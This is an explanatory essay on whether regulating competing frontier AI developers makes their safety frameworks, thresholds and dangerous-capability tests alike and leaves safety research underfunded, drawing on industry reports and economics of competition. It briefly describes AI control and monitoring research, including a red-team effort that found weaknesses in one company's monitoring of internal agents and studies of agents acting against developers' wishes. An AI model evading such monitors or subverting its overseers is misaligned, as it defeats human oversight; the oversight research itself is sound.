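# Does regulating competing AI developers make their safety practices alike and leave safety research underfunded?

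## What is the worry about regulating competing AI developers?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems and compete for customers, staff and the technical lead. Governments have started to regulate them. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a July 2026 Illinois law adds a yearly outside audit from 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026).

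Critics of regulating competing AI developers tend to make two claims together. The likeness claim is that regulation makes the developers' safety practices alike, so that they all run the same tests, set the same limits and miss the same dangers. The funding claim is that regulation leaves safety research underfunded, because a company competing for market share will pay for whatever the regulator checks and drop costly work whose benefits go mostly to other people.

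Neither claim implies the other. Developers could have very similar safety practices and still fund a great deal of safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses roughly this kind of scheme, in which the law would require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer they own together, in effect pushing them into a joint venture on safety research. Conversely, five developers could each use their own tests and private danger limits, differ on nearly everything, and fund no safety research beyond what their next product launch needs. The goals of varied practices and well-funded research can even conflict, because when one company publishes a good method and all its rivals adopt it, the industry becomes more uniform.

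Homogeneity here means the degree to which developers use the same safety methods, tests, thresholds and suppliers. It matters which of these one compares, because two safety plans can have the same chapter headings and still differ in how the company decides that a model is dangerous. Homogeneity is also not bad in itself. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of scientists, variety among developers' plans makes coordination and standardisation harder but may also show over time which approaches work best (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

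### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Legislators need something they can measure, so California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, defines frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law covers broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

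A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025. Most frameworks deal with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. They commonly describe how the company tests its models, how it protects them from theft, and how it will respond to a bad result, up to halting development. Their central feature is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky with the general formula, an "if-then commitment" that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger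 protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, SB 53 has made these commitments legally binding for large frontier developers in California, and the state can fine a developer up to one million dollars for each violation.

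### Three kinds of competition

The word "competition" covers at least three contests in this debate, and people often use evidence about one of them to argue about another.

AI developers compete for customers and for the technical lead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that this competition could become a race to the bottom, in which model development outpaces safeguards and safety investment. An article in Lawfare holds that the race is already under way. But competing for customers may affect safety differently from competing for the lead. The original *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that large first-mover advantages tend to reward risk-taking, while a company that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust. Some people hope for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the most careful company. *Don't rely on a race to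 the top* doubts that this works fast enough, since Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Even if slow, such copying would make safety practices more alike without any regulator.

The private bodies that check developers would also compete with one another. In a regulatory market, for example, government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, and firms must buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose this for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (Clark works at Anthropic). They intend the private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, which the licence is supposed to guarantee. Critics doubt that a licence can guarantee quality. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, who would then have a financial motive to be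 lenient. A California law signed in September 2026 sets up a voluntary version, in which the state can approve "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check an AI developer against set criteria. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that the law doesn't require any developer to submit to an audit. Competition among verifiers most directly affects how strict the checks are. Whether it also makes developers' practices more or less alike depends on how many verifiers there are and how much their methods differ.

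Finally, governments compete for companies and for national advantage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises the concern that the United Kingdom's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight", with AI companies moving away to avoid strict rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments may also hold back from safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the strongest version of this reasoning, which holds that a country that slows its developers gives up its strategic position without gaining any safety, because foreign rivals use its safety research for free and race ahead on capability. This competition affects both how strict the rules are and whether governments align them or leave developers facing several different sets.

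### Three kinds of rule

Uniform regulation means that every covered developer faces the same legal requirements. Developers' practices may still differ, depending on how much the requirements specify.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the standard way to sort rules, which is by whether they apply to a firm's planning, its actions or its results. Rules about actions prescribe the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. Rules about results require an outcome, such as keeping emissions below a maximum level, and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules apply to planning. They require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and usually show that it follows the plan.

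Coglianese and Lazer's account of meat inspection shows how a planning rule works. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a practice known as "poke and sniff", which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry plant to list the hazards at every stage of its process, find the points where it could control them, set a limit at each point, and keep records. The plant chooses the limits. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant does not need approval in advance. Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules work well where firms differ from one another and where the regulator finds results hard to measure. Catastrophic harm from AI meets the second condition, because a regulator cannot set a limit on accidents by counting catastrophes that have not happened.

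SB 53 is largely a planning rule, in which the developer writes a framework and must then follow it. The Illinois audit works the same way, since the auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan. Other AI rules are mixed. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard for generative AI that prescribes a method by requiring a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also sets an outcome, because the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Required outcomes can be much vaguer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the sample principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and someone would still have to decide what that means for a given model.

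The claim that regulation makes safety practices alike is most plausible for rules that prescribe methods, since they are meant to make firms do the same thing. Coglianese and Lazer also mention a side effect that connects this claim to the one about underfunded safety research. Polluters who have to install a particular control technology may come to rely on it and neglect other changes that would have cut their use of toxic chemicals in the first place. Rules about outcomes and rules about planning leave firms more room to differ, but firms may not use it, because a company required to write its own plan can borrow most of someone else's.

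### Four kinds of safety work

The funding claim is about safety research, but companies use "safety" to mean several different kinds of work, and competition gives them different reasons to do each.

A public good is something that others can use without paying for it or using it up. Free riding means benefiting from work that others paid for without contributing to it. The usual prediction is that people will produce less of the good than they would if they counted its benefits to everyone, which is called underprovision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that individual actors in AI have an incentive to free-ride on others' safety investments even when they all recognise the collective benefit.

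Compliance testing is the testing and paperwork that a law, or a developer's binding framework, requires for a particular model. It is mostly a private good, because the developer gets permission to sell or some protection in court, while rivals learn little they can use. Published results do inform the public. Hiring an outsider to do the testing does not make it independent research. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

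Safeguards for the firm's own product include filters that catch dangerous requests and security around the model's files. A rival cannot use a filter on another firm's servers, so the safeguard itself is also a private good. But the people it protects may never have been customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that produces intimate images of people without their consent. Protection against a large-scale disaster is fully a public good, because nobody can limit it to those who paid. So a developer has a good commercial reason to build the safeguards its customers notice and a weaker one to build those that protect strangers.

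General research that the developer publishes comes closest to a pure public good. Examples are a new way to train models to resist attack, or a technique for keeping control of a model that is trying to subvert its overseers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, markets undersupply this kind of exploratory work because much of the benefit spills over to others and the costs are fixed and come up front. An unpublished finding would not be used up if others used it, but they have no access to it. Even a published method is not quite a pure public good, since a rival needs skilled staff and computing power to apply it, and the company that found it has a head start.

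Safety research is independent when the developer does not control its questions or publication. Once published, it is as much a public good as the developer's own papers, and it can also help others judge the developer without relying on the developer's word. But independent researchers need access to the models, and the company decides who may study them closely. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a law requiring each laboratory to release a small version of its frontier model, trained with identical data and objectives, for outsiders to study.

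These categories are hard to separate. One estimate is that proposed American safety rules would add only 1–2% to what developers already spend. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that this figure holds only if testing for regulators is strictly separate from the testing and research that laboratories do anyway. Any total for "safety spending" has the same problem, because a company could double it by hiring compliance staff while its published research shrank.

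### What would count as evidence

Developers might use the same tests because they copied each other, read the same papers or hired from the same pool, so shared tests alone would not show that regulation made their practices alike. According to Lawfare, every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. That coordination could make their practices alike without any law. Testing whether regulation is the cause requires comparing the developers as they are with the same developers without the regulation. In practice, that means measuring the same features (methods, tests, thresholds, suppliers) before and after a rule takes effect, or in firms that a rule covers and similar firms that it does not. The claim would be weaker if practices stayed as varied under the rule as before it, or grew alike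 at the same rate where no rule applied.

The claim that regulation "leaves" safety research underfunded could mean two things. It could mean that regulation causes the shortfall, perhaps because money goes to compliance instead of general and independent research. Testing this again requires comparing the same firms with and without the regulation, to see whether it reduced such research. Or it could mean only that competition causes the shortfall and regulation fails to fix it, in which case the comparison is between the same firms with and without competition. Someone who accepted only the second claim would want additional rules or public money rather than fewer rules.

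Whether safety research is "underfunded" also depends on the standard used. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI provider that supplies several competing firms. It compares the safety investment that the market produces with the level that would maximise the industry's profit and the level that would maximise welfare. Investment could be too low by one of these standards and not by the other. A fall in spending over time is a separate matter from both, because it does not show that the earlier level was right.

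Nobody can observe frontier developers with and without a rule at the same time. In other industries, researchers have instead compared firms that are subject to a rule with firms that are not. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares factories in the 14 American states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with factories in states that did not, following just over 31,000 in total. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen firms, and one state's law can reach most of them, which leaves hardly any unregulated firms for comparison.

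Mathematical models can make the comparison by assumption. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard and calculate how much a developer would invest in response. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a calculation of the "without competition" case, which removes the contest between three laboratories and changes nothing else, though the result is only as good as the assumptions about what the laboratories want. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The histories of older industries come closer to an experiment. Electricity and telephone companies ran research programmes before governments opened their markets to competitors, so one can compare the same company's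 research before and after the change.

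## How alike are frontier developers' safety practices?

The largest American developers have written safety frameworks that cover nearly the same topics but make different commitments. Their practices are harder to observe, but their published test results suggest that they use similar testing methods, sometimes with questions from the same supplier, and judge the results by different standards. The leading Chinese developers and the French company Mistral have not published frameworks.

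### The outline of the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy of it. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often the company will test, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, so that inadequate testing doesn't make a dangerous model look safe.

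These totals understate how similar the leaders' frameworks are. METR credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with all nine elements, along with Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, which are not usually thought to build the most capable models, account for 13 of the 19 missing entries. The main exception among the leaders is xAI, whose framework lacks conditions for halting development, a testing schedule and a commitment to draw out models' full abilities.

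The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, but they differ on other dangers. At the time of METR's count, Google DeepMind's framework also covered harmful manipulation and models that work against their operators, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's dealt with quite different problems, including child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

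A weakness of this kind of checklist is that it counts an element as present however little the company promises about it. METR warns that each policy is unique. For example, it notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most of the others. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

The twelve companies are also a selective sample, since it includes only companies that had published a framework. Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge first made at the 2024 Seoul summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral and the Chinese companies MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Including them would make the industry look much less uniform.

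METR's count dates from December 2025, and some frameworks have changed since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. A checklist could easily miss this kind of change, because it would still mark a framework as having a condition for halting development even if that condition had become much weaker.

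### What the frameworks commit companies to

A more detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall.

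The ceiling is higher than the best company's score only when different companies are strong on different criteria. Suppose that two criteria count equally, and that one company scores 50% and 0% while another scores 0% and 50%. Each company averages 25%, but the ceiling, which averages the best score on each criterion, is 50%. If both companies had scored 25% on both criteria, the ceiling would also be 25%. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall but was 20 points below the ceiling, so at least one rival had made stronger commitments than Anthropic on some criteria.

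But the gap is a poor measure of how much the frameworks vary. The ceiling depends only on the highest score for each criterion, so one unusual company can raise it even if the other eleven are identical. The criterion on executive risk officers comes close to this. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a position in detail, three other companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. Scoring also involves judgement, and the highest of twelve scores will tend to be one where the scorer was generous. The median of 18% doesn't show that the companies near it are alike either, since they may have earned their points on different criteria.

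The size of the gap differs a lot by subject:

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from established industries, but that some methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. On this reading, the frameworks differ most in their offices, committees and audits, and less in how they measure danger, partly because no company scores well on measurement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. These shared omissions also make the frameworks alike, but a count of common elements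 would miss them.

These scores all measure written commitments, and mostly whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. A company may do more or less than it promises. Many promises also contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, so two companies could publish the same sentence and act on it quite differently.

### One threshold compared: cyberattacks

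Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test how well their models can hack, but their frameworks attach different consequences to the results. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the three companies' wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want common minimum thresholds, which gives them some reason to stress the differences, but they quote each threshold, so their interpretation is easy to check.

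OpenAI defines two levels of hacking capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

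Google DeepMind has one level, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 said that advanced hacking abilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. METR's *Published company policies* lists a later version, 3.1, which does not seem to add a threshold, since the Future of Life Institute marks decisions under the policy as "not applicable" in its entry on cyber risk for Claude Opus 4.7. METR's December 2025 comparison lists cyber operations among the dangers that Anthropic's policy covers. That was a fair description of version 2.2, which discussed the danger without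 committing Anthropic to any particular response.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's concerns how much harm would follow. To translate between them, Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $10 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. A new model that raises the chance of success to 2% raises expected harm to $200 million. Whether the model reaches OpenAI's High level depends on whether it automates the attack, while reaching Google DeepMind's level depends on whether the extra $100 million a year is "severe", for which the threshold gives no figure. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same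 model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

They still think these two levels describe roughly the same harm and that the companies could align them. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. Any common threshold would be hard to quantify. Their own calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative.

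How alike the companies' practices are also depends on the danger. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a common number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing, which they believe already fits the language used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So the three companies may be close to agreement on one danger while one of them has no threshold for another.

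### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Thresholds matter only if a company tests for them. When they release a model, most leading developers publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests they ran. The Future of Life Institute collected this information up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed nine companies, five of which answered.

The grades in its index reflect how good the reviewers thought each company's practices were, so they are not much use for measuring how alike those practices are. They range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87, but their practices could still differ. The Institute also campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and a different panel might have graded more generously. The tables behind the grades, a selection of which follows, are more helpful because they list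 the tests each company reported.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical tests | Cyber tests | Company's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attempts by 11 experts to get dangerous help; virology questions; evading checks on DNA orders | 35 hacking challenges; 1,507 tasks reproducing known flaws; attacks on the Firefox browser | Biology: strong safeguards needed. Cyber: no threshold |
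| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 350 virology questions; 108 laboratory protocol questions; protein and DNA design | Hacking challenges; 15 simulated networks; attacks on well-protected real software | High but not Critical for both |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Virology and laboratory questions; attack scenarios written by experts | 50 challenges covering four skills; harder multi-stage attacks | Below the threshold for both, but at an early-warning level for cyber |
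| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge; laboratory debugging; multi-step scientific tasks | Hacking challenges; social engineering | Biology: high risk before safeguards, moderate or lower after. Cyber: moderate |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Questions on virology, protocols and gene cloning | Knowledge questions; hacking challenges | No risk level given |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details given | One public benchmark, reported as a measure of skill | No framework |
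| DeepSeek, V4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | No framework |

The five American companies have many safety practices in common. All of them test for biological and cyber risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the non-profit SecureBio about troubleshooting laboratory work, and OpenAI's 350 virology questions also come from SecureBio. For cyber risk, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic and OpenAI have found that their latest models solve nearly all of these challenges, and both also run harder tests on real software.

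Developers differ more in what they compare test results with. OpenAI compares some scores with those of people with PhDs. On one laboratory troubleshooting test, for instance, its reference point is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Google DeepMind compares its model's help in attack scenarios with what someone could find on the web, and Meta compares its model with a group of other models. A model could easily look alarming by one comparison and unremarkable by another if, for example, it beats most experts but adds little to what rival models already offer.

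The companies also make their decisions about risk in different ways. OpenAI cited numerical limits set in advance when it decided that GPT-5.5 was below the Critical level for biology. Google DeepMind describes its decision on biological risk as holistic and led by experts. To decide whether Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, Anthropic looked at the trend in its models' capabilities and relied on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. These differences seem more important than whether a company uses 35 hacking challenges or 50, because the way a company decides determines what a given score leads to.

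The verdicts alone are weak evidence of how alike the companies' practices are. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber risk, while Google DeepMind found Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold. The verdicts could differ because OpenAI's model was better at hacking, because OpenAI's threshold is lower, or both. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same model through each company's full procedure.

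Developers differ in which version of a model they test, and this can change what a test means. Anthropic and Meta tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI ran some of its cyber tests on a version that refuses less often. Testing these versions gives a better idea of what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version that went through the final round of testing. Google DeepMind changed its model after that round, though it described the changes.

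None of the companies ran a human uplift trial on the model that the index examined. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Comparing the two groups measures the danger the model adds more directly than a question set does.

### Outside testers

Several developers rely on the same few outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cyber abilities of both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also brought in the institute's American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), SecureBio, and the security company Irregular. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to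 its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning those models write out as they work.

Outside testers work on less uniform terms. The index's reviewers thought that Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited their testers' independence by paying them, and complained that other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish freely. The timing of outside testing also differs, though outsiders mostly can't see how. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to its own internal use of the model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

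The index's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". "Minimal external footprint" seems a little harsh, since METR has published outside reviews of two of Anthropic's risk reports, though reviewing a report is much less demanding than auditing the tests behind it.

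### Training and monitoring

Developers reveal less about how they train models to be safe. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes several methods as common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that would get high ratings. In adversarial training, the developer invents attacks that provoke harmful behaviour and trains the model to resist them. Some researchers also remove dangerous material from the data before training. Developers then add filters and monitoring around the finished model, so that one layer may catch what another misses.

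Companies that share these methods may still train their models to do different things. Two developers could both collect human ratings but give the raters opposite instructions about when a model should refuse. Outsiders have little information about such differences, because only Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, publish a specification of how their models should behave. Companies may also train for goals that their rivals do not share. For example, while training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways of selectively reducing the model's hacking abilities.

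Monitoring is even harder to compare, because the word can refer to monitoring users' requests, the model's answers, its internal computations, or the hardware it runs on. Much of the activity of most interest happens inside the company, where AI agents write code and run experiments. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The test is some evidence of how well one company's system worked in early 2026, but judging whether other companies' monitoring has the same weaknesses would take similar tests.

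### Developers with no published framework

The widest differences are between companies that publish safety frameworks and those that don't. Future of Life Institute reviewers found no framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Neither DeepSeek's documentation for V4 nor Alibaba's for Qwen 3.5 Max mentioned any test for biological or cyber risk. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether an AI can find flaws in real software. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess danger, but Z.ai presented its score as a measure of what the model can do, so developers that share a test may not all use it to make safety decisions.

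This doesn't show that the Chinese companies do no such testing, because the index depends on what companies disclose, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey. Z.ai did answer, and the reviewers credited it with some safeguards for internal use and some preparation for responding to incidents. Chinese companies have to register their algorithms, carry out security assessments before release and label AI-generated content, and in practice they follow a detailed national standard for those assessments. No binding national rule requires them to test for the catastrophic risks that American frameworks focus on. Their practices may therefore be quite similar to one another on ordinary harmful content, which a comparison of frontier frameworks barely covers.

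Mistral said that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is reasonable for some safeguards, because a developer cannot filter requests or monitor use once people run the model on their own computers. The objection is less convincing for tests before release, because a developer that cannot withdraw a model has, if anything, more reason to find out first what it can do.

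## Do competition and common rules make safety practices more alike?

Much of the similarity between frontier developers' safety practices predates the laws that now apply to them. METR counted the common elements of twelve safety frameworks in December 2025, before California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a framework, took effect on January 1, 2026. The requirement can't have produced elements that companies had already written down, although some companies may have been preparing for the law. Competition is another possible cause, and economists have argued for almost a century about whether it makes rivals more alike.

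### Why rivals might cluster

The best-known argument that it does comes from Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*. He imagined buyers spread evenly along a street with two shops that sell the same product. Each buyer counts both the price and the cost of carrying the goods home, and goes to whichever shop is cheaper overall. Shop A stands at distance *a* from one end of the street and shop B at distance *b* from the other. The boundary between their customers falls at the point where

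A's price + cost of the trip to A = B's price + cost of the trip to B

Each shop sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. When neither has a reason to change its price, B's profit is

B's profit = (c/2) × (l + (b − a)/3)²

where l is the length of the street and c is the cost of carrying the goods one unit of distance. The profit rises with b, so B gains by moving inward, toward A. In Hotelling's own example the street is 35 units long, c is 1, A is 4 units from its end and B is 1 unit from its end. A earns 648 and B earns 578. If B moves to 7 units from its end, the formula gives B 648 and A 578. B now has more customers behind it, for whom A is always the longer trip.

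Buyers as a whole are worse off when the two shops crowd together. Some buyers travel about half the length of the street when both shops are near the middle, but nobody would have to travel more than a quarter of it if the shops were a quarter of the way in from each end.

Hotelling meant distance to stand for any quality on which products differ, such as the sweetness of cider. He thought the same incentive to resemble rivals explained why the Republican and Democratic parties had such similar platforms. But he noted that a seller who copies a rival exactly risks a price war. If people buy less of a product that suits them badly, a new seller will also differ somewhat from its rival, though less than would be best for buyers.

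Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that the price war is a more serious problem than Hotelling realised. When the two shops are close together, each can take all the other's customers with a slightly lower price, so no stable pair of prices exists and the formula above no longer holds. They concluded that Hotelling's model can't be used to predict whether sellers gather at the centre. If the cost of a trip rises with the square of the distance, stable prices exist wherever the shops are, and the sellers move as far apart as they can. Most later models with more realistic assumptions also predict that sellers spread out.

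Price competition gives sellers a reason to be different, so the case for clustering is strongest where they don't compete on price. The economist Peter Steiner analysed one such case in 1952, broadcasting, where listeners pay nothing. Suppose that 70% of listeners want music, 30% want talk, and nobody will listen to anything but their first choice. Two independent stations will both play music, because each will get 35% of listeners, more than the 30% it would get with talk. A company that owned both stations would offer one of each, since a second music station would only take listeners from the first. A third independent station would choose talk, because a third of the music audience is only about 23% of listeners. So a few competitors may duplicate each other where a monopolist would not, and a larger number may restore the variety. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people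 listen only to their first choice. If talk listeners would put up with music, a monopolist could save money by closing the talk station.

These arguments concern features that customers notice and choose by. Customers notice how often a model refuses requests, so competition may well pull developers toward similar refusal policies. Very few customers would change supplier because of the questions a developer uses to test for biological risk, so Hotelling's argument doesn't predict much about whether those tests will become more alike.

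### The radio mergers

Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, used a change in American law to test whether fewer competitors means less variety. Until 1996 a company could own at most three or four commercial radio stations in a local market. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the limit to between five and eight, with higher limits in markets with more stations, and many mergers followed. Because the law allowed more consolidation in large markets than in small ones, Berry and Waldfogel could compare how variety changed in the two groups. They measured variety by the number of programming formats, such as country or classical, on offer in each of 243 markets in 1993 and 1997.

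| Stations in the market in 1993 | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The largest markets lost the most owners and gained the fewest stations, but they gained the most formats. In Berry and Waldfogel's main estimate, each owner a market lost was associated with about 0.3 fewer new stations and 0.15 more formats.

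The result for stations and the finding that consolidation raised the number of formats per station are both robust. The result for the total number of formats is weaker. It loses statistical significance when Berry and Waldfogel use population instead of the legal size bands to predict consolidation. When they use 1989 data on 158 markets to remove earlier trends, the effect on total formats is close to zero, and one simpler version of that test shows consolidation reducing variety. The safest reading is that mergers did not reduce the number of formats and may have increased it.

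Formats are also a rough measure of what people hear, since 14 of the top 30 songs on rock stations were in the top 30 on alternative stations too. Owners tended to give their stations in the same market similar formats like these. About 28% of pairs of stations with the same owner and market had similar but not identical formats, compared with 22% of same-owner pairs in different markets and 18% of all pairs. Berry and Waldfogel suspect that owners were filling gaps that a new competitor might have used, but note that savings on selling local advertising could also explain the pattern.

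A later study makes the gain in variety more doubtful. Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, found that companies that bought competing music stations made those stations less alike. But the stations became more like those of other owners, so total variety did not rise, and their new listeners came from rivals in the same format.

The radio evidence is a reason to doubt that having more competitors automatically increases variety. It is limited evidence about safety practices, because programming is the product listeners choose, whereas a safety test is a step in making a product. It also concerns who owns the competitors, while the AI laws regulate conduct rather than ownership.

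### Why organisations copy one another

Hotelling attributed part of the sameness he saw to "fashion and imitation". Sociologists explain those forces more fully, and their account fits safety practices better because it doesn't depend on customers noticing the practices. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three mechanisms that make organisations in the same field so similar.

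- Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others on whom the organisation depends.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know what works copies one that seems successful.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training bring the same idea of good practice to every employer.

An organization can face coercive pressure to conform even without a rule about its methods. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio and Powell recall that WNET, a New York public television station, depended on government money. After the Reagan administration cut that money, the station felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

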